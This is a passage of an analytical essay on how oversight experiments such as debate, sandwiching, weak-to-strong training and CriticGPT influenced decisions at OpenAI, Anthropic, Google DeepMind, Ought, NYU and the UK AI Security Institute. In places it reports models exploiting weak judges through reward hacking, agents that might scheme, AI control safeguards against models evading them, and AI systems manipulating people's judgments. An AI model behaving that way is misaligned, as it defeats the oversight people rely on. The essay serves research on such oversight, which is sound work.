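The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made a more optimistic case in a 2025 essay, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some projects have a single number to improve, such as PGR. Most experimental work on alignment is closer to ordinary science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with new experiments. What he calls conceptual research, such as developing an overall safety strategy, can't be tested this way, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about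 it.

Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, which people have a good record of evaluating. If agents could do this research as well as the best human experts, companies could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, including scalable oversight, and then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. At first, these methods would only have to work on research at the level of top experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than research by a superintelligent system.

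He also expects commercial pressure to help, because the same evaluation problems hold back automation in medicine and AI development. But he sees several ways the plan could fail. Agents might scheme, good examples of alignment research might be too scarce for training, or companies might not allow enough time and computing power. The experiments might also show that even the best oversight methods have limited effect.

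The Anthropic studies support his optimism about problems with a clear score. They provide much less evidence about ordinary science, where someone has to decide which experiment is worth running and how to interpret its result.

### Greenblatt on when to defer

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, discusses deferring to AI systems, which means letting them do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks deferring in a hurry is very dangerous and would much rather have more time. If there is no more time, he thinks the safest choice is to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems would be harder to supervise and more likely to scheme.

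His plan assumes that researchers have dealt with scheming separately. They would then test whether the systems do good work on problems that are hard to check. They could test the systems in another field where experts already know the answers, or ask them to reproduce unpublished research.

They could also deliberately weaken supervision during training and use better supervision to check the outcome. This is close to sandwiching, and it might show how performance changes as supervision gets worse. If performance drops sharply, people should not trust the system on work they can't check at all.

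Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is verification. A project equivalent to several years of human work might take people many months or even years to check, and he is unsure whether scalable oversight can speed this up enough. Designing the tests also takes human judgement, which agents cannot easily replace before people are ready to trust them. But a company could defer to agents partially, letting them run experiments while people continue to make the strategic decisions.

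### Where the three arguments conflict

Carlsmith thinks further experiments will expose most mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues trust experimental work less, because even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to read a transcript, and these can distort the larger conclusions.

Carlsmith's optimism seems reasonable for sandwiching experiments as long as experts or known answers provide an independent check on the outcome. That check does not cover what the result implies about a model that no expert can evaluate. Agents could therefore run many of these experiments before anyone trusts them to decide what the results mean for deployment. Carlsmith might well accept this, since he regards a safety case as partly conceptual. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to automate alignment research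 safely, while Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement may fail on these conceptual questions.

Greenblatt disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how good an agent's judgement has to be. He thinks systems with judgement as good as that of thoughtful safety researchers would probably be adequate, even though those researchers disagree with each other. The systems could pursue several approaches at once and make their successors more trustworthy. If people defer to a well-prepared system, he guesses it has a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over other dangers. Bowkis and colleagues think that a system trained on flawed human judgement will inherit the flaws, and that an error in assessing one generation of models could undermine the assessment of the next.

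They also set different standards. Greenblatt would defer if deferring looked better than the alternatives available at the time, even at considerable risk. Bowkis and colleagues ask whether the safety assessment would be accurate. A company could therefore have good reason to defer in an emergency without having a sound basis for telling the public that its system was safe.

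## What decided the fate of oversight programmes at AI companies

Someone at the company has to decide how much staff and computing time oversight research gets, whether people or AI agents do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all run oversight experiments, so each could draw on its own results when making these decisions.

It is easy to give those results too much credit or blame. OpenAI published mixed results on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023 and disbanded the team responsible five months later. A company that had lost faith in the research would have acted in that order, but so would one that wanted the computing time for something else. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and choosing between them requires other evidence. Each explanation below gets one of three grades:

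- **Documented:** the company, or people with direct knowledge of events, gave this as a reason.
- **Plausible:** the explanation fits the circumstances but rests on inference.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not favour the explanation over its rivals.

A documented reason may still not be the real one, since companies and departing employees both have reputations to protect.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

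In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem.

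Training such a system requires feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate. OpenAI planned to get this feedback through scalable oversight. It also wanted to learn how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

Early experimental results had some influence on OpenAI's decision to launch the programme. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed its optimism partly to ideas that had "shown promise in preliminary experiments", and partly to better measures of progress and the chance to study many of the problems in existing models. It did not single out any sandwiching study.

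OpenAI also promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever explained the schedule. The pledge could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. After ten months, an even 5 per cent a year would have given the team about 4 per cent. On the slowest schedule, OpenAI could have kept its promise with less than 1 per cent by that point, and nobody could have proved a breach until the final year. Researchers who receive a pledge like this should ask for a minimum amount each quarter.

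### What the team had found by December 2023

The PGR of nearly 80 per cent that Burns and colleagues reported came from the most favourable of their three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of the improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
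| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of intermediate models helped, especially with larger models |
| Preference data for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Intermediate models did not help, and even the best method left most of the problem unsolved |

The preference data were closest to OpenAI's product, because the company uses models trained on such data to steer ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues also found that when the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on the preference data and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the true answers. More encouragingly, larger models copied fewer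 of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

These results could have supported more funding or less. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, which gives a company that expects to build such models a strong reason to fund that research. But an executive who wanted a better product within a year could have looked at the 10 per cent and put the money elsewhere. The results therefore can't explain OpenAI's decision without evidence of how its leaders interpreted them.

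### The end of Superalignment

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and later said he regretted it. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

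Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing time. Sutskever's farewell message contained no criticism.

OpenAI gave a different account, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun this weeks earlier. If so, the reorganisation started before the resignations and may have helped cause them.

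| Explanation | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted safety work inside its other research teams | The company's own statement | Documented |
| Leike left because of a conflict over priorities and computing time | His posts, and half a dozen people who told Kahn that the team got nothing close to the promised share | Documented |
| The team lost its protector when Sutskever lost his influence | Five of Kahn's sources said access to computing time worsened after November 2023, but another said it had been poor from the start | Plausible |
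| OpenAI now preferred testing current models to preparing for much more capable ones | Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described this approach after the team had ended | Plausible |
| The research results were disappointing | None of the accounts by Axios, Kahn, or Goldman and Kahn gives this reason | Unknown |

The second row explains why Leike left, not why OpenAI ended the team. His departure would have made ending it easier, but the company could have appointed a new leader.

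Funding may also have affected the results. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of computing time had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. If so, a disappointing record would have been partly a result of OpenAI's earlier decisions. Anyone weighing a null result from a company should therefore ask whether the team had the resources its experiment needed, as well as whether the judges had enough time.

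Later that month, Altman announced a Safety and Security Committee, whose job was to recommend decisions on the safety and security of OpenAI's projects. This differs from inventing and testing oversight methods, though Fortune (2024) described the committee as a new team with the same task as the old one.

### A positive result after the team had gone

Within two months of the team's end, its scalable oversight group published one of the field's most practical results. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT.

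Ordinary raters are poorly suited to training a critic because they may miss the same errors it does. To train CriticGPT, OpenAI researchers therefore paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors recorded each bug and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which they used to train CriticGPT. As in sandwiching, the test relied on people who knew an answer that the reviewers did not.

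Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the code themselves, taking about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 per cent on ChatGPT's own errors. The researchers estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few bugs.

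McAleese and colleagues think people did worse than CriticGPT mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their specialist knowledge. The sample of ChatGPT's own errors included only those an earlier rater had noticed, so we can't tell from it whether CriticGPT finds errors that everyone overlooks. CriticGPT also sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it made fewer false reports than it did alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

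The researchers collected their data over several months, so they must have started well before May 2024 and probably had some encouraging results by then. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI ended the team because oversight research was failing. It is unknown whether its executives considered these results.

The method also suited the company's new emphasis on current models, since nearly all the code came from ChatGPT's own training process. Work with an immediate use like this could plausibly continue in another team more easily than research on supervising superhuman systems.

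But many of the people left. By August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), they included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on the weak-to-strong study. Counting Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the study's 12 authors had left. OpenAI could reassign the remaining staff and keep the published methods, but it had lost much of the group that knew which ideas had already failed and why.

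### The same plan at Anthropic

Anthropic's oversight research began with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a chatbot, and later moved to studying debate. A 2023 update from an Anthropic researcher described training models as both debaters and judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls those initial results promising.

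By April 2026, Anthropic was using AI agents to do weak-to-strong research. Wen and colleagues say they automated it because they had more promising ideas than researchers, and time spent on well-defined problems took people away from vaguer, riskier work that needed human judgement. They chose weak-to-strong training because it resembles the problem of supervising a more capable system and has a clear score. They also hope that a general solution would let agents move on to problems that lack a clear score. Their stated reasons do not include an assessment of debate.

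Leike and Kirchner, who co-wrote the study, had worked on the original experiments at OpenAI. The agents used the measure of success from those experiments, and OpenAI's 2023 plan had also been to automate alignment research. The researchers plausibly brought the agenda with them. If so, anyone who judged weak-to-strong research by what happened to Superalignment would have given up on it just as it was moving to a competitor. Funders can learn more about an agenda's prospects from where its researchers go than from what happens to their team.

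It is unknown whether disappointing debate results led Anthropic to change its emphasis. It isn't even clear that debate lost support, because a company's publications are a poor guide to how its researchers spend their time. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that most of Google DeepMind's effort on scalable oversight was going into debate experiments it had not yet published, so anyone counting its papers would have thought the company was losing interest.

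The agendas also overlap. Anthropic's researchers tuned four methods by hand for comparison with the agents. One of these methods trained the strong model to write critiques for its weaker teacher, much as CriticGPT did for people. Moving staff from debate to weak-to-strong training therefore doesn't necessarily mean giving up on critics.

### Why Google DeepMind kept backing debate

Google DeepMind has explained its choice of agenda in more detail. Shah and colleagues call scalable oversight "amplified oversight" and aim for feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all of the system's reasons and reflecting on them for as long as necessary.

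Their review of the evidence covers the null results from Parrish and colleagues and the mixed findings that followed, some of them from their own company. They also cite a 2024 study by David Rein, with mostly negative results, in which models debated code before judges who could not program. They still planned to focus most heavily on debate.

They gave two reasons. The theory behind debate lets researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman systems exist, and language models let them test other parts in practice. They also compared debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, and were more hopeful about improving the feedback than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it. They are therefore on record as giving a theoretical argument more weight than mixed experimental results.

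That was a reasonable decision at the time. Most of the experiments had used prompted debaters, so the null results were weak evidence about models trained to debate. But the theory had problems too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem of obfuscated arguments and say that whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute is still a major focus of research. They prefer debate because they judge these difficulties easier to overcome than those of generalisation, though others could reasonably disagree.

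The team's plan for future debate research lists questions for theorists and experimenters, but doesn't name a result that would persuade the team to change course. Elsewhere, the team says it prioritises areas that already have empirical support and areas that seem necessary for reducing risk. A poor result can lower the priority of the first kind of area, but it has much less effect on the second, because the company would still need a way to supervise systems that people can't evaluate.

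Timing probably mattered too. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they mainly wanted methods that would be easy to add to existing training. Debate is one such method, because a company can run it as a form of reinforcement learning. But they don't mention this ease of adoption when explaining why they prefer debate to weak-to-strong generalisation, so we can only say that it plausibly influenced that choice.

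### A programme that negative results did cut back

The same team made a very different decision about sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. In 2024, its research on how language models work focused on these tools. The team then tried them on various practical tasks, got what Shah and Farquhar call "primarily negative results", and moved most of its effort to other topics.

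In this case, the people responsible said that this result changed their decision, so the causal claim is documented. But the work did not end completely, since the team later released another set of these tools for outside researchers.

Both programmes had disappointing results, but only the one on sparse autoencoders lost most of its staff time. One plausible reason is that the team had tried sparse autoencoders on the kind of work they were supposed to help with, whereas the 2024 experiments had not tested debate as a training method. The interpretability researchers also had other useful work to move to. They helped build probes, simpler detectors that read a model's internal activity, which Google now uses against misuse. A team that wants its experiments to affect decisions should therefore test a method in its intended use and compare it with what the staff would otherwise work on.

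The team's strategy also changed for other reasons, none of which came from an oversight experiment. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main model family, because they seemed unlike future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. It also wants to be ready if near-future models start to drive that research themselves. The team therefore focuses more on getting its methods into Google's products.

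Rohin Shah, who leads the team, argued in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that deciding what safety work to do is easier than getting it done within a company's competing constraints. An oversight method that needs little computing time and few changes to existing systems may therefore win support over a slightly more accurate one. OpenAI's refusals to grant extra computing time are an extreme example of such constraints.

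### The first results from training

Google DeepMind used prompted debaters in 2024 partly because they were cheap, and partly to find suitable tasks and baselines before paying for training. The clearest influence of those experiments was to help the researchers decide how to study debate, though the results did not settle whether to continue.

The training study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a less capable Gemini model as the judge. The judge read only the solution in the baseline, but in debate it also read a critique of up to 150 words. The same model learned to write both solutions and critiques, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the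 results and to train a third version as an upper bound for comparison.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With debate, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The best scores on new problems were 72.6 per cent for the baseline, 74.7 per cent for debate and 77.3 per cent for the model trained on correct answers:

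share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The PGR of 0.45 is measured from the baseline, while studies of weak-to-strong generalisation measure from the weak supervisor's score. Here the weak supervisor is the judge, which solved 66.7 per cent of the problems by itself. Measured from that score, the baseline recovers about 56 per cent of the gap and debate about 76 per cent. Anyone comparing the 0.45 with a PGR from one of those studies would therefore underestimate debate.

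The gain of 2 points is small, but Kenton and colleagues think the lack of a later decline matters more. A company without the correct answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so it would probably train the baseline for too long. The comparison is not quite even, because debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning could itself delay when a model starts to exploit the judge.

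When the researchers used an even less capable judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but adding a rebuttal to the debate compensated for this. That result is some evidence that back-and-forth exchange helps, although it made no difference when Elasky and colleagues tested it without training.

Debate also needed restrictions. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something limits them. Wells and colleagues had seen critics do this in a similar experiment. Kenton and colleagues note that the earlier team had used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training, and had restricted how long the model could reason. These differences might explain the conflicting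 results, but confirming that would require an experiment that varied them separately.

This study can't have been a reason for the 2025 plan, which came out more than a year earlier. Early results may plausibly have helped the debate programme keep its staff in the meantime. The researchers call their findings a positive update on whether debate is feasible, so they at least treat them as a reason to continue.

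### Oversight evidence in safety documents

A company could also use these experiments to justify releasing a model. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a model is not dangerously misaligned, and oversight experiments could contribute to two of them.

| Argument | Main evidence | Possible use of oversight experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of its capabilities | Little |
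| The company would notice harmful actions and stop them | Attempts by testers to get harmful actions past the safeguards | Measuring whether reviewers with AI help recognise such actions |
| Training rewards the intended goal | Analysis of the training process | Measuring whether judges reward correct and honest work |
| The model's internal workings show that it is safe | Interpretability research | Little |

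In April 2025, Shah and colleagues considered the argument from inability appropriate for the models of the time, but thought it might soon stop applying. As long as a company can rely on that argument, it has little use for debate results in a safety document, however good they are.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro fits this explanation. Shah and Farquhar's list of research that the report draws on includes tests of whether the model can act stealthily or recognise its own situation, work on whether people can follow its written reasoning, and evaluations of manipulation and cyberattacks, but not debate. The list may be incomplete, so debate's absence is only weak evidence that oversight experiments played no part in the assessment.

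Oversight experiments could become more important once a model is capable enough to cause severe harm, because the company would then need evidence that its safeguards or its training work. A study like the one on maths problems could measure how often a judge rewards wrong answers, but not how the model behaves in situations that training never covered. Shah and colleagues identify this as a significant difficulty for any argument based on what training rewards.

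## What decided it at nonprofits, funders and government institutes

Much of the early work on oversight happened outside the large AI companies. Nonprofits and universities have less computing power and often depend on a few donors, so they may drop a research agenda for reasons that have little to do with its results. Asking what results each organization had, what reason it gave for its decision and what else had changed by then helps separate the causes. The grades used for the AI companies (documented, plausible and unknown) also apply here.

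### Ought's film reviews

Ought was a nonprofit research lab that tested factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard question into parts that people can handle separately. Language models were too weak for this in 2018, so Ought used people. Jungwon Byun, who ran Ought with its founder Andreas Stuhlmüller, described the experiments in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Byun said participants stood in for superintelligent systems. One person read a whole text, and another who had read much less had to evaluate that person's work.

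Ought first had participants divide up the work of producing an answer. According to *Progress Update October 2019*, it then switched to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's answer, with more than 60 participants working a combined 150-plus hours a week.

Ought (2020) reported the last of these experiments, which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of this argument, without the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the method classified the main claim as false.

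The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 69 per cent of claims correctly. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones.

After seeing the data, the researchers chose the settings that produced that 69 per cent, namely how to combine the judges' estimates and the threshold the result had to reach. With two other choices of settings, accuracy was 59 per cent (29 of 49 claims) and 55 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 of 49 right about one time in eight. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

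The experiment also left the central claim of factored cognition untested. Judges were 65 per cent accurate when they assessed the main claim directly from the quotations, and 69 per cent accurate when the argument had a layer of smaller claims in between. Ought acknowledged that it could not tell from these results whether the extra layer helped.

Its analysis of the errors was more informative. In one case, the main claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did. The second expert could have explained this in a sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations, so the fault was probably in the test. Some true claims failed for a reason that had more to do with the idea itself. A critic can show over a whole paragraph that a film is good without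 stating it in any one sentence, and quotations from that paragraph don't convey it.

Ought proposed allowing explanations, simplifying the steps and building larger arguments. Another experiment could have tested whether each of these fixes helped. But *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* says the experiments ended in late 2019, before the report proposing the fixes came out.

### Why Ought turned to a product

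By October 2020, Ought had built Elicit, then a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) called factored cognition and debate "yet unproven approaches", but Ought still expected to need something like them to make AI systems reason better than people. The paper presented forecasting as a place to develop these methods. Ought later decided that the hard part of most forecasts was the research behind them, and turned Elicit into an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers.

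Ought explained why it chose to build a product in *AMA Ought*, a 2022 question-and-answer session. A product suited an agenda built on reasoning steps that people endorse, because it attracted users who cared about good reasoning. The team also got faster feedback and liked building things. Byun told Latent Space that a product seemed a more direct way to have an effect, because someone else has to put published research into practice. She dates the decision to early 2021, but Elicit already existed then, so Ought probably decided in stages. Models had also improved, and Stuhlmüller said that if Ought had had such models in 2017, it could have run its experiments on them instead of on people.

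The appeal of a product is therefore a documented reason. The inconclusive results may have made a product more appealing, but Ought did not give them as a reason in either account.

Evans (2020) announced the film-review results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Years later, the researcher Wei Dai asked below that post what had happened to the follow-up experiments, and what this implied about factored cognition as an approach to alignment. What happened to them implies very little about the approach, because Ought's reasons for building a product would have applied almost equally if the experiment had succeeded. A stopping rule written in 2019 would have given Dai an answer. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, argued that people could trade examples for and against factored cognition forever, and that the more interesting question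 was how researchers should update on results, perhaps with some form of preregistration.

Money played a larger part in Ought's next decision. By July 2022, Ought had received about $9 million in grants from its main funders, including $5 million from the Future Fund. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed that fund, which closed when FTX collapsed that November. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate company, so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Elicit raised $9 million and took on most of Ought's staff. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years. The loss of the Future Fund plausibly made the need for funding more urgent, though the board's statement does not mention this.

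Elicit continued part of the agenda. To decide whether a study was double-blind, for example, it could ask a model whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, which a user can easily check. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Byun and Stuhlmüller still describe their approach as supervising each step of a system's reasoning. According to Latent Space, Elicit reached $1 million in annual revenue within four months of launch. That revenue is good evidence that researchers find the tool useful, but a sandwiching experiment would have to show that they notice its mistakes.

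### Christiano, Barnes and Redwood Research

The discovery of obfuscated arguments led Barnes and Christiano to favour theory and machine-learning experiments over further debates between people. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that concentrated on theory. His documented preference for theory after the debate experiments may also have led him to found ARC, but he had worked on theory for years and might have founded it anyway.

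Barnes joined ARC and built a team that tested whether models had dangerous capabilities. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023. We can infer little about debate from her move, because she might have given up on it or might still have believed in it but thought capability tests were more urgent.

Redwood Research worked on adversarial training and interpretability before it turned to AI control, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. Its researchers argued that companies could test such safeguards without first finding out whether the model was trying to cause harm.

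### New York University's debate researchers

The New York University group kept working on debate after its two null results in 2022, and its next experiments were more successful. Several of its researchers then left. Sam Bowman, who led the group, went to Anthropic, and David Rein went to METR.

In a late-2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on the successful experiments, discussed what the research still lacked. The group had hired half of the university's debate team, but it had tested debate only on reading comprehension and had not yet shown that debate could train models to be reliably truthful. Michael said models were not very good at debating or judging, so this training would need many people and a lot of feedback. He expected it to take the kind of investment that companies already make in RLHF, which would favour organisations with far more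 money than a university.

He had also become interested in a different problem. Suppose a manager asks a model for a program, and an overseer uses debate to check that the program does what the manager asked. The manager may have meant something other than what they asked for, or may want something else after more thought, and debate about the program does not solve either problem.

Michael proposed to study this with what he called specification sandwiching. A person writes down what they want, reflects on it with an AI system's help and then revises it. The experiment succeeds if the person later sees that the first version was mistaken. An audience member asked where the correct answers would come from. Michael conceded that a system could manipulate someone into preferring the new version, and said that researchers would have to find out when people's later judgments can be trusted.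 This is a serious weakness because the only judge is the person whom the protocol may have misled, whereas in ordinary sandwiching the experts who check the outcome have had no contact with the protocol.

Michael himself described cost as an obstacle. Cost and departures plausibly did more than any result to slow the university's work on debate. The results were improving at the time, so disappointment with them is an unlikely explanation.

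### The UK AI Security Institute

Irving took the debate agenda with him to the UK's AI Security Institute, although the results available then were mixed.

Debate was also useful to the institute regardless of those results. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues turned the gaps in the case for debate into a list of research problems. The list is useful even if debate eventually fails, because researchers would have to solve some of the same problems for other oversight methods.

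Irving's arrival plausibly explains why the institute chose debate over other agendas. The institute reviews the safety of other organisations' models, so it would have had a reason to study safety cases without him, but it could have started with a different method.

In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with more than £15 million. It supports experiments on AI systems and work in fields including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Some of this could fill gaps in the case for debate. For example, complexity theorists can look for protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments, and cognitive scientists can study the mistakes that human judges consistently make. But the fund covers too many topics to count as a bet on debate, and the institute's researchers, including Bowkis and colleagues, have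 also published doubts about the method.

### A funder's priorities and its critics

In 2021, Cotra's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), was still unsure whether to prioritise sandwiching and was not inviting applications for such work. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that she was moving from research towards grantmaking and trying to work out which technical alignment projects to fund.

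Open Philanthropy's (2025) call for proposals listed 21 areas of technical safety research. It marked its favourites, which included research on jailbreaks, and the areas where it would set a high bar. The call mentioned debate and critique as protocols that researchers could test with control evaluations, which replace the usual model with one that is deliberately trying to cause harm.

A researcher working on debate training objected in an online discussion that the call put too little emphasis on making systems do what their developers intend. The researcher would have ranked some areas higher, including scalable oversight work that trains the systems. Many recent studies had only prompted models, but the theory of debate describes how systems behave once they have been trained to play well. The researcher admitted that such work requires near-frontier models and a lot of computing power,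 and produces fewer papers for the money, but argued that some researchers at universities and nonprofits should attempt it anyway, because those sectors are much larger than the frontier companies put together.

Another researcher replied, with low confidence, that funding this work might change little. If debate improves feedback, people who want more useful models will probably discover that themselves. If it doesn't, companies will have little reason to adopt it, because the evidence that it reduces risk is weak. The argument amounts to a calculation:

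value of funding = chance of success × chance that companies would not have done the work anyway × chance that they use it

Suppose a debate project has a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.8 chance that companies would do the same work. A second project has a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.2 chance that companies would do it. If companies would certainly use either result, we can compare the projects by multiplying each one's chance of success by the chance that companies wouldn't do the work. This gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the debate project and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the other. A sandwiching experiment mainly changes the chance of success, and it would have to raise the debate project's chance above 0.4 to make that project the better choice.

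The first commenter disputed the estimate of what companies would do. Debate involves many small design decisions, and each attempt is expensive because two systems learn at once, so a company could easily try it briefly and give up. Google DeepMind's later experiment on maths problems partly supports both the commenter and the estimate. Debate worked there only after the researchers limited the length of critiques, a detail that a brief attempt might miss. But a company did this work, although through its safety researchers rather than a team trying to improve a product.

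The two also agreed on more than their opening positions suggested, including that the call had left out some promising work on debate. The first thought debate did not work yet, but gave it a better than even chance of producing decent results in at least one domain by the end of 2025. The second was interested in testing debate against scheming models, or against subtle reward hacking that ordinary measures of feedback quality miss.

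In a 2026 exchange about the whole field's priorities, one researcher argued that current models behave better than many people had expected at this level of ability. For instance, they generally admit mistakes when asked. The researcher concluded that the field invests too much in research on scheming relative to scalable oversight.

A second researcher agreed that the field had neglected ways to make AI systems better at conceptual work that is very hard to check, but thought it had neglected AI control too. They guessed that a third of the risk comes from systems that scheme before AI has made human researchers obsolete, and two-thirds from later systems, but favoured putting about 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier problem because it is easier to make progress on.

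These figures imply a large difference in how productive the two kinds of work are. If effort should be proportional to the size of each risk multiplied by how readily work reduces it, then:

1.5 = (1/3 ÷ 2/3) × productivity ratio

The ratio is 3, so work on early scheming would have to be three times as productive. If the two were equally productive, the same risk estimates would justify twice as much effort on the later problem. The first researcher doubted that the difference was so large, however. There are many ways to prepare for handing research over to AI systems, such as building environments to train automated alignment researchers, while the options for dealing with scheming seemed narrower. A third participant questioned whether such environments count as oversight research, because people would eventually be unable to tell whether the systems were doing good work.

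Oversight experiments could help settle how productive oversight research is if they showed how much protocols improve with each year of effort, which a single comparison between debate and consultancy can't show.

### How often results were decisive

| Decision | Results at the time | Most likely reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought replaces its experiments with Elicit | Inconclusive | A more attractive alternative | Documented |
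| Ought sells Elicit | No newer factored evaluation results | Need for funding | Documented |
| Christiano turns from human debates to theory | Obfuscated arguments | An obstacle in the idea itself | Documented |
| Barnes turns to capability tests | Obfuscated arguments | A more attractive alternative | Plausible |
| New York University's researchers move on | Positive, on one kind of task | Departures and cost | Plausible |
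| The AI Security Institute takes up debate | Mixed | Irving's arrival and the need for safety cases | Plausible |
| Open Philanthropy ranks its 2025 research areas | Mixed | No clear evidence for one reason | Unknown |

Experimental findings clearly changed the direction of work in only one of these seven decisions, where the finding was the obfuscated arguments problem. None of the seven clearly depended on an accuracy score. The New York University group continued after two null results and lost people after a success.

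Whether an agenda survives at a particular organisation is therefore weak evidence of its merit. A funder who reads that a lab has stopped work on a protocol should ask the people who left whether they would resume it with enough money and better models. The funder could then tell whether they lacked resources or had lost confidence in the work.

These seven decisions are a small sample, and all of them left a public record. Funders seldom publish the applications they reject, and a team that drops a protocol after a poor pilot may never write about it. Results could easily be decisive more often in those cases, because a team loses little by stopping after a pilot and doesn't need anyone else to agree.

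## Which oversight experiments are worth paying for now

Accuracy scores may seldom settle what happens to a research agenda, so whether a funder should pay for more of them depends on what the funder would do differently after seeing the results.

### The value of a test

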